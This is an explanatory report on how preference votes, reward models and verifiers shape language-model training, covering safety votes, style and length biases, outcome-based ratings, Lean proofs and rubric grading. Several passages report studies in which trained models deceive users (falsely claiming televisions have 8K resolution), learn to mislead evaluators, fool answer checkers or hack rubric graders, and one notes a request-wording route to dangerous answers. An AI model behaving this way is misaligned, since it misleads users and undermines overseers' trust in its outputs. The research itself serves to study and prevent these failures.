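Chatbot Arena's visitors voted against more than overcautious refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found correct refusals of toxic requests, often next to an unsafe answer that visitors preferred. Visitors also voted against answers that avoided sexual content, and this preference remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

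Chatbot Arena voters have usually written the request themselves and want a response to it, and any harm may fall on somebody else. For the part of HH-RLHF that concerns harm, annotators were told to pick the more harmful answer, and the dataset treats the other one as preferred. The same person could reasonably vote for an answer on Chatbot Arena and, as a paid annotator, mark it as the more harmful of the two.

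A reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes learned to favour unsafe answers. It got only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety prompts right, compared with 25% for guessing. Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2% right, with no clear loss in the other domains. The paper calls this a 37% improvement, but the gain is 37 percentage points.

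The same correction changed how language models ranked on Chatbot Arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, enough to turn an even contest into a 66% win rate, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. This safer standard came from Movva and colleagues rather than from the votes. They decided that the safe answer should win and overruled the people who had chosen the other one.

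Developers often combine several preference datasets, and the proportions can determine whether the reward model scores refusals higher than other answers. Suppose refusals of dangerous requests win 35% of the votes in one dataset and 60% in another, and the reward model can't distinguish the two datasets' prompts. If three-quarters of the votes come from the first dataset, refusals win 41% overall, and the RLHF formula with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 divides the odds of refusing by about 1,200. If three-quarters come from the second dataset, refusals win 54%, and the formula multiplies those odds by about 20. Refusals lose their majority when the first dataset's share of the votes reaches 40%, and that share may depend only on which data was cheaper to collect.

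If the reward model can tell the datasets apart, it may learn both preferences. It could then reward refusing requests that resemble those in HH-RLHF and complying with requests that resemble those in Chatbot Arena. A user could get a dangerous answer by wording a request like one from Chatbot Arena.

### Separate votes for helpfulness and harm

A single vote has to reflect both how helpful and how harmful an answer is. Suppose annotators judge an answer by its helpfulness minus its harm. In one pair, the franker answer is 1 point more helpful and 0.6 points more harmful. In another, it is 3 points more helpful and 2.6 points more harmful. Its net advantage is 0.4 points in both pairs, so it wins about 60% of the votes in each. If a developer later decides that harm should count double, the franker answer should lose by 0.2 points in the first pair and 2.2 in the second, but the developer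 can't infer that difference from the votes because both pairs have about the same split.

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from researchers at Peking University, avoids this by recording separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer. A developer can fit one model to each set of votes and combine them afterwards:

combined score = helpfulness score − λ × harm score

If annotators label helpfulness and harm separately, the developer can change λ, the weight on harm, without collecting new votes. Separate labels also make conflicting datasets easier to use, because an annotator can record that an answer is both more helpful and more dangerous without deciding which matters more.

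An earlier version of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study used only one of the two scores. Beaver, a reward model from the Peking University group, scored the safe answer higher in only 14.2% of pairs. The paper calls this a failure to discriminate between safe and unsafe answers, but random scoring would have given about 50%. Beaver's scores distinguished the two quite well and were usually higher for the unsafe answer, probably because its developers had trained it to score helpfulness and built a separate model to score harm.

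Separate votes still don't determine λ. The harm score, like any Bradley-Terry score, reflects how widely people agree that one answer is worse, not how much damage that answer could do.

### How safe is safe enough

A developer deciding whether to show an answer to a user needs to know whether it is safe enough. Pairwise comparisons don't establish this because they don't fix the absolute level of the scores. A cut-off such as "withhold anything below −2" may also work for one reward model and be useless for another, because their scoring scales can differ. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared scores for sentences that differed only in gendered wording, and the average gap per occupation was about 27 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 points for ArmoRM. They attribute the larger gap to Eurus-RM-7B's scoring scale, not to an unusually strong bias.

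The right cut-off depends on the consequences. If an answer is worth 1 point to each honest user and does 10,000 points of harm each time someone misuses it, it does more harm than good when more than about 1 user in 10,000 misuses it. Pairwise votes don't measure either the harm from misuse or how often it happens.

Developers can also ask annotators for an absolute judgement. PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, labels each answer as safe or unsafe. But such labels depend on how strict the annotators are. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this with the PluriHarms ratings, counting a prompt as harmful if most of a random group of five people rated it above 50. They report that leaving out the less consistent raters changed whether a prompt counted as harmful in 18.6% of cases.

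The 18.6% figure seems too high and appears to be the sum of two separate results. According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11 (7.3%). Leaving out inconsistent raters therefore probably reverses the verdict on closer to 11% of prompts. The share would be smaller for ordinary prompts, since PluriHarms concentrates on borderline cases.

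The verdicts changed partly because the more consistent raters were stricter, with ratings about 13 points higher on average. Adding 13 points to every rating keeps the prompts in the same order but moves those rated between 37 and 50 into the harmful range. A strict annotator and a lenient one can therefore make the same pairwise choices but disagree about which answers are acceptable.

It also isn't clear that the consistent raters were better judges. Ghafouri and colleagues called people inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot among prompts about the same kind of harm, compared with their ratings in general. But Li and colleagues had deliberately included prompts of different severity, so someone who carefully distinguished mild requests from serious ones could look less consistent than someone who gave every prompt about weapons a 90. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering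 out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

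## Usefulness

Users usually vote on an answer before they know what they will achieve with it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a field study by Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), one participant thought a chatbot's recipe looked useful. Some steps turned out to be confusing, so the participant needed help from YouTube, and the meal was disappointing.

A vote for the more useful answer could mean that it looks more helpful, that it does what the user asked, or that it will help the user later. Annotators know whether an answer looks helpful to them. They can often check whether it does what the user asked by comparing it with the prompt, at least when the request is explicit. Even here, reward models score low on precise instructions. Annotators can only predict whether an answer will help the user later.

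### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with the scores they gave chatbot answers. Before talking to any chatbot, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness had the highest average, 89.6, followed by factuality at 88.7. Each participant then held up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The study covers 29,347 of these answers, from 21 models.

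The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were proxies for qualities from the survey. For example, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words as a proxy for factuality. The other five, such as length, weren't covered by the survey. The researchers then used a regression to compare answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how many points a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features added to the rating.

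| Feature | Survey quality it stands for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer wording | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Absence of defects such as cut-off text | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven measures of surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, longer answers still scored higher, but the effect of length was about a third as large.

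The text measures are too crude to show that people ask for facts and then reward length. A count of numbers and capitalised words is just as high when the numbers are wrong, and it had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. Length was more strongly related to their judgments of factuality.

A poor measure can make a quality look unimportant. Suppose people care only about how informative an answer seems, and this impression has a correlation of 0.1 with the text measure of informativeness and 0.5 with length. If the two measures are uncorrelated, a regression will give length five times as much weight as the informativeness measure.

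Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the qualities through other participants' opinions. They averaged how factual, creative or helpful one half of the participants had found each model's answers, and used these averages to test whether people in the other half who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. The extra reward per standard deviation of priority was 0.08 points with the text measures, which could easily be chance, and 0.93 points with other participants' opinions. The second figure fell close to zero (−0.06) when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, so a general liking for good models doesn't explain the result.

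People's stated priorities are therefore some evidence of what they reward, but this evidence is still about how answers look. The opinions came from readers who saw the same cues, and these readers thought longer answers were more factual. The opinions also described whole models rather than single answers, and participants gave them only for the answers they preferred. Average ratings for different qualities were highly correlated across the 21 models. The study had no gold labels, so it couldn't determine whether participants rewarded true answers.

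### Length and formatting

In written feedback, at least 24% of PRISM participants asked for more length or detail at some point, and at least 7% asked for less. The true shares are probably higher, because the automatic rules used to find these requests missed most of them. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The weight on length averaged 0.23 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer the shorter answer when the other features are equal.

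Matched pairs of answers can show whether length or formatting causes a preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a language model to create such pairs by rewriting answers to add one feature, such as list formatting or padding. The model then rewrote the new versions to remove that feature, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

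Reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 15%, which implies that most people chose the list in roughly three-quarters of the pairs or more. Reward models also preferred padded answers 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, which also included jargon, vagueness and flattery, the presence of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (0.36). Since people liked the lists, they must have disliked some of the other features.

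The paper then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was labeled worse. This brought the models closer to people's choices on vagueness, jargon and length, but moved them further away on lists, because people had preferred answers with lists. The change on lists is an improvement only if lists make answers more attractive without making them more useful, which can't be determined from the votes.

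The length people prefer may also differ from the most useful length. In an experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a chatbot's answer was correct. They had an estimated 54% chance of noticing that an answer was wrong if it was of medium length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Rewarding length could therefore favour answers whose mistakes are harder to notice.

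### What style controls change

Public voting sites try to separate style from substance statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the method there in 2024. They added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + sum over style features of (weight × difference in style)

The difference in length is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. Length had by far the largest weight. With these controls, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

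The most thorough recent test, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. It controls for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. With the other features equal, an answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 52.6% win rate. The increase in odds was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for varied vocabulary. These effects are small on a single vote, but they add up when a model always writes in the same style. Applying all the controls moved 36 of 116 models at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

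The adjusted ranking did not agree better with tests of ability than the original did, though it should have if the controls removed only superficial appeal. Among 38 models, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. The correlation was 0.70 after controlling for formatting alone and 0.64 with the full controls. The results on narrower benchmarks were mostly similar, though too uncertain to show that the adjusted ranking is worse.

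One explanation is that style and quality are correlated. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example that explaining the reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better. Controlling for length then removes some of the credit for the reasoning. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and say that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could distinguish between the two explanations.

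Evaluators also choose what counts as style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. A user may reasonably find a faster answer more useful, but someone comparing text quality would want to leave speed out.

### Ratings after the outcome is known

A developer could wait until users know how things turned out instead of correcting for appearances. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier version that simulates the outcome. In the main setting, a chatbot advises a customer who has to decide whether to buy one of three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. The customer might, for instance, need a television with 8K resolution.

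One study trained chatbots on thousands of comparisons by a language model playing the customer. The simulated customer judged the conversation immediately in one version, and after learning whether the product met its needs in the other. Training on immediate judgements raised satisfaction while making customers worse off. In one example, the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution.

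Liang and colleagues then tested one chatbot of each kind on 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
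|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so votes cast then would probably have split about evenly, even though one chatbot left its customers much worse off.

The simulation works by having a simulator, rather than the customer, predict the outcome. A customer who rates the service right away relies on expectations that the chatbot has shaped, and false promises raise those expectations. They can't affect a simulator that isn't given the promises, but its predictions can still be wrong. If it wrongly predicted that a certain adapter fits a certain laptop, training would reward chatbots for recommending that adapter.

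A simulated outcome is a good substitute for a real one when someone already knows what determines the real one. In this study, success depended mostly on one entry in a table the researchers had written. Simulating whether a patient will recover or a business plan will succeed is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect may need a more elaborate method. The participants were also shopping for an assigned need and read replies prepared in advance, so even the human results measure a simplified kind of usefulness.

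### Evidence from ordinary use

Field studies that compare early and late judgements are rare and small. Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations, and asked again when they opened an email that seemed related, on average 44 hours later. Over two weeks this produced 71 pairs of ratings, most from people who had asked for homework help.

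Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8 (p = 0.045), but this result would not remain significant after correcting for the five qualities tested. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 cases and rose in 3, which was not statistically significant. The interviews are more informative. One participant read ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, confidently told colleagues about it, and then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. An annotator could not have predicted that embarrassment from the text alone, but could have caught the error by looking up the policy.

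*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar pattern in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It used an automatic classifier to find conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on such help, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. These cases were often identified by the users' regret, so their low ratings are unsurprising.

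Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so they had no reason to change their ratings. Waiting for the outcome helps only if users learn what it was and connect it with the answer. An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports this. Assistants with good, mixed and bad records were about equally persuasive unless participants got feedback after each conversation.

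### Where the user is the authority

For some requests, no later result or outside standard could overrule the user. If someone asks for a birthday poem and prefers the sillier of two drafts, no fact about poetry makes that choice a mistake. The same is true of the tone of a letter or the amount of detail in an explanation someone reads for pleasure. In these cases, the user's preference is the evidence of which answer is more useful, and an expert who disagrees only has a different taste.

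Fixed rules about style can easily misjudge answers whose style is part of what the user wants. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an extension of the site's style controls to emojis and tone, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers did so 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the second result reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. Controlling for tone would discount part of what made those answers good. Flattery is a harder case, since it can please users while misleading them about the quality of their work.

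By this argument, authority belongs to the person who made the request, not to whoever votes. A paid annotator can only guess which poem would suit a stranger's friend. People can also change their minds about taste and personal values. Some users who regretted sending messages written by Claude said "it wasn't me". Their later judgement is better evidence than their first reaction, but it is still their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them.

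A reward model would need information about who is asking and what they like to serve the 9% or so who may prefer short answers, and this is hard to learn from a few conversations. In the PRISM data, a model of the participants' shared preferences ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding information about the individual improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the shared preferences improved it by 1.11. Participants' written feedback, which included requests for shorter or longer answers, was one of the two most helpful kinds of personal information. Asking users about preferences like these may work better than inferring them from votes.

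The user isn't the authority on matters of fact. A patient can judge whether an explanation of a prescription is too blunt, but usually not whether the dose is right.

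## What references and verifiers add

To check whether a dose is right, a grader needs something besides the two answers. This can be a reference, such as a dosing table or the text a question is about, or a verifier, which is a procedure that checks one property of an answer without relying on votes.

### Grading answers without the text

A disputed experiment shows how much a reference can matter. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two tasks and had people judge the results. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and could consult the story. In the programming task, they had ten minutes and could run the program.

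After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but hardly any more were correct. Evaluators also missed more of the wrong answers. The share they approved rose from 41% to 65% on the reading task with one of the study's two reward models, and by 18 points on programs.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task received the question, the two options and the argument it was scoring, but not the story. The language model received only the first few hundred words of the story, which in about 88% of cases weren't enough to determine the answer. Neither model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could reward little except persuasiveness.

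The critics repeated the reading experiment with a reward model trained on general preference data. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read a text of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The full text therefore accounted for most of the gain, and a reward model trained on ordinary votes can apparently reward correct answers once it has something to check them against. But because both models received the full story together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better grading. The missing text also can't fully explain the original result, because in the new run with cut stories, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

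In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen's team said they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They also noted that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. That is a fair description of some real grading, but it means the experiment shows what happens when the grader can't check the answer, rather than what RLHF does in general. The critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers from Wen's models still stands.

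### Six kinds of check

A grader could use the story to check answers about it. Other qualities need other kinds of checks, and each kind establishes something narrower than whether the answer is good overall.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass certifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | The final answer and a reference answer | The two match | Faulty reasoning, and right answers in an unexpected form |
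| Unit tests | A program, and inputs with their expected outputs | The program gives those outputs | Behaviour on other inputs |
| Instruction checker | An answer, and code that tests each constraint | The answer meets the constraints as coded | Tone, and instructions that the code misinterprets |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | The statement follows | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
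| Evidence search | Claims from the answer, and documents | The documents support the claims | Errors in the documents, and irrelevant claims |
| Rubric | An answer, and a list of criteria for a language model to apply | The model thinks the answer meets them | Anything not on the list, and the model's mistakes |

### Comparing with a known answer

For mathematics problems, a simple program can extract the final answer, put it in a standard form and compare it with the reference. It would pass the earlier solution of √(x + 6) = x despite the invalid step. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether passing such a solution is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to reward. If the aim is valid reasoning, the program has wrongly accepted the solution.

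Checkers also reject right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set of problems. A fixed set of rules may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

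As with votes, random errors would weaken the signal without reversing it. With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones,

average reward for right answers − average reward for wrong answers = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

If a verifier rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of incorrect ones, the difference between their acceptance rates is 0.85 instead of 1. But real errors follow patterns. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes research in which systematic false acceptances made training stall or collapse, and the outcome depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

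Two of the error patterns that *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) simulates show why it matters which errors a checker makes. One checker rejects every answer in a certain mathematical format. A language model can switch to another format without losing accuracy. Another checker accepts any number within 10% of the right one, so a model that is always slightly off gets full marks and training doesn't correct the error.

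*Where the Verifier Fails* also describes a way to find a checker's errors without a human judge. A developer rewords a correct answer without changing its meaning. If the checker rejects the new version, it has made a mistake. The developer can also change the answer's meaning to test whether the checker accepts a wrong answer.

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that fixed rules miss. Huang and colleagues had one re-examine the answers a rule-based checker had rejected, then trained a model using the combined verdicts as the reward. The trained model averaged 57.3% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 55.0% for a model trained with the rule-based checker alone.

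Training the checking model then improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the language model learned to produce patterns that fooled the checker, and the language model's best average was only 55.6%. In separate tests, even empty characters or garbled text could fool checkers that write out their reasoning, while a type that gives only a verdict was harder to fool. As with reward models, accuracy on a fixed test didn't predict how reliable a checker would be during training.

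### Running the answer

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output, so they don't show whether the program is correct on other inputs. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. They did this to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This reward matched human approval better than the full set of tests did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49). After training, the model wrote some programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were still wrong.

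Even carefully built test suites let wrong programs through. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that the tests in two popular coding benchmarks have limited coverage, and cites earlier work showing that no amount of computing power can overcome this by generating programs until one passes. The reason is simple:

share of passing programs that are right = right / (right + wrong but passing)

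If 30% of the programs a model writes are right and another 10% are wrong but pass the verifier, 75% of the passing programs are right. On a harder problem, where 2% are right and 6% are wrong but pass, only 25% of the passing programs are right. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is right.

Code can check some properties of ordinary text too, such as a word limit or a required keyword. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) automated this with a language model that picks out the checkable constraints in a prompt, writes a short Python script for each one, and repairs any script that fails to run. The answer's score is the share of constraints it meets.

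In each test pair, one answer met every constraint and the other broke at least one. The full system, which combines an instruction checker, a fact checker and an ordinary reward model, chose the right answer 75.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% without the instruction checker. The instruction checker's scripts can run without errors and still test the wrong thing, such as 100 characters when the user asked for 100 words.

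### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checking gives the strongest guarantee of the six. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, however confident or elegant the argument sounds, so it catches the errors in reasoning that voters miss.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with some code for the proof checker Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

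None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the faulty argument, since the step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before. Only three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code were withdrawn, but that number may grow. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof, and a mathematician who spoke to Retraction Watch suspected that people would find more errors.

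Lean certifies the formal statement, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Xena gives an example of a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful, but nobody can prove it, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone excluded zero but accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof based on a seventeenth-century argument, and the label "Fermat's Last Theorem, checked in Lean" would be wrong.

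For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it stated their main theorems.

An expert can often, but not always, compare the two statements in minutes. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Understanding the formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a mistake in such a delicate list would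 probably have made the theorem false.

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no formal statement to begin with. Nobody can put "is this advice sound?" into Lean.

### Checking claims against evidence

For factual claims, a verifier can split an answer into separate statements, search for documents about each one and ask a language model whether the documents support it. This checks only that the answer agrees with the documents, and an answer can do that and still be false. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document says that the novel came out in 1949, and the answer says that Orwell wrote it that year. A careless check would pass this answer, although Orwell wrote the book in 1948.

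Ma and colleagues trained a reward model to judge first whether each sentence matches the documents, and then whether it is true. It found false sentences better than the alternatives did, but still not well. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of false sentences it caught with the share of flagged sentences that were false, was 0.34 out of 1.

Using such checks as a reward is harder still. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five published methods for making answers more accurate. No method significantly improved accuracy on either of two sets of short questions. On one set, two methods cut accuracy from 41.6% to 23.1% and 17.0%. On longer answers, the only significant improvements were one very small gain and one that came from extremely short answers.

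The rewards help to explain why. One of them, FactGRPO, is based mainly on this ratio:

supported claims / (1 + all claims)

Suppose evidence supports 80% of the claims in each of two answers. An answer with 5 claims gets 4/6, or 0.67, while one with 20 claims gets 16/21, or 0.76. The longer answer scores higher although it is no more accurate. The reward also credits claims that are true but irrelevant, so a biography of a painter could earn points by stating that Paris is in France. About 36% of the biographies from the model trained on this reward contained such claims, though they were about as common in the other methods' long answers.

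Another method, FAITH, had the opposite problem because its reward model accepts any answer that appears within the reference answer. This favours very short replies, and the trained model often wrote a single word. On biographies, it had the highest share of supported claims, 37.4%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers higher than the other methods' answers only because the latter failed its format check.

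Each method had only one small training run, and some runs used much less computing power than the original research, so the methods may work better at full scale. The measurements were also unreliable. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the wider web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, a bigger change than any method produced in the models that wrote full answers. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The checker treats a true claim as false if the search finds no support for it, so this kind of reward may discourage models from stating obscure facts.

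### Rubrics that a model applies

Many good answers have no single correct form. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and have a language model decide which ones an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn those decisions into a score:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller lists the maximum dose (essential), a warning about liver disease (important) and an explanation of the limit (optional). An answer that gives the dose and the explanation but no warning gets 1.3 / 2, or 0.65. The researchers got better results when they gave the grading model the whole rubric and asked it for one overall score.

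A reference also helps here, because whoever writes the rubric can see what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no reference | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
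| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer improved the result by 7.8 percentage points without a rubric and by 3.9 with one. The advantage of rubrics is harder to interpret, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics. A model that has learned to satisfy such criteria would do well on it even if its answers were no better in other ways.

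Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with the same grader as Gunjal's group, GPT-4o mini, and compared the grader's decisions with those of three stronger models. Before training, GPT-4o mini gave credit that the stronger models would have withheld on 10.3% of medical criteria. During training, the researchers repeatedly checked the criteria for which the trained model had just started to get credit. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end.

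An error rate that looks tolerable on ordinary answers can therefore become much worse in training. A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem, with the share staying between 15% and 21%.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the mistakes, they gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example one that stated the maximum dose but not the required warning. In 35%, they read something into the answer that it didn't say. In the rest, they accepted a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific point.

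A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric, though. With the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who saw only the answers preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because most criteria are about whether an answer mentions something, so an answer can gain points by mentioning more. The judges were all language models, so people might not agree with them.

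### Combining checks with preferences

Most of these checks ignore whether an answer is clear, polite or pleasant to read, which votes record well. The obvious solution is to use both. Peng and colleagues add them together:

reward = λ × preference score + sum over checks of (weight × result of the check)

A language model first decides which of two checks a prompt needs, one for instructions and one for facts. To save time, the fact checker looks only at claims on which the two answers differ. It writes a question about each difference, gathers evidence and scores both answers. The preference score comes from ArmoRM. The table shows how often each system chose the better answer in three sets of pairs. In the hard RM-Bench pairs, style favours the wrong answer.

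| System | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench, knowledge | Instructions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 34.6% | 51.9% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 15.0% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Both, with checks | 60.2% | 68.2% | 78.0% |
| Both, with checks and web search | 59.7% | 60.7% | 76.1% |

The combination was much better than either model alone. Surprisingly, web search made it slightly worse, perhaps because the results contained irrelevant material. Without search, the fact check relies only on what GPT-4o mini learned in training. So most of the improvement on factual questions came from asking the model about specific differences between the answers instead of which answer was better. This makes good use of the information the model learned, but it can't correct errors in that information.

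Peng's group set λ and all the weights to 1, which works only if the preference scores are on a suitable scale. Each check adds at most 1 point, which is a lot on ArmoRM's scale. On the much larger scale of Eurus-RM-7B, the same checks would rarely change which answer wins.

Adding a correctness bonus to the preference score also lets a well-liked answer make up for a failed check. If a wrong answer has a preference score of 2.4 and a right one has 1.2, a 1-point bonus for being right still leaves the wrong answer ahead, by 2.4 to 2.2. A developer could instead reject every answer that fails the check and use preferences only to choose among the rest. This stops preferences from outweighing a failed check, but it relies heavily on the checker. If the checker wrongly fails 14% of correct answers, as the rule-based ones do, the developer would lose all of those, however good they were otherwise.

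Developers can also use different rewards for different prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system that checks responses against known answers where they exist and applies rubrics to open-ended questions. This combination did better than either reward alone. The survey also mentions rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

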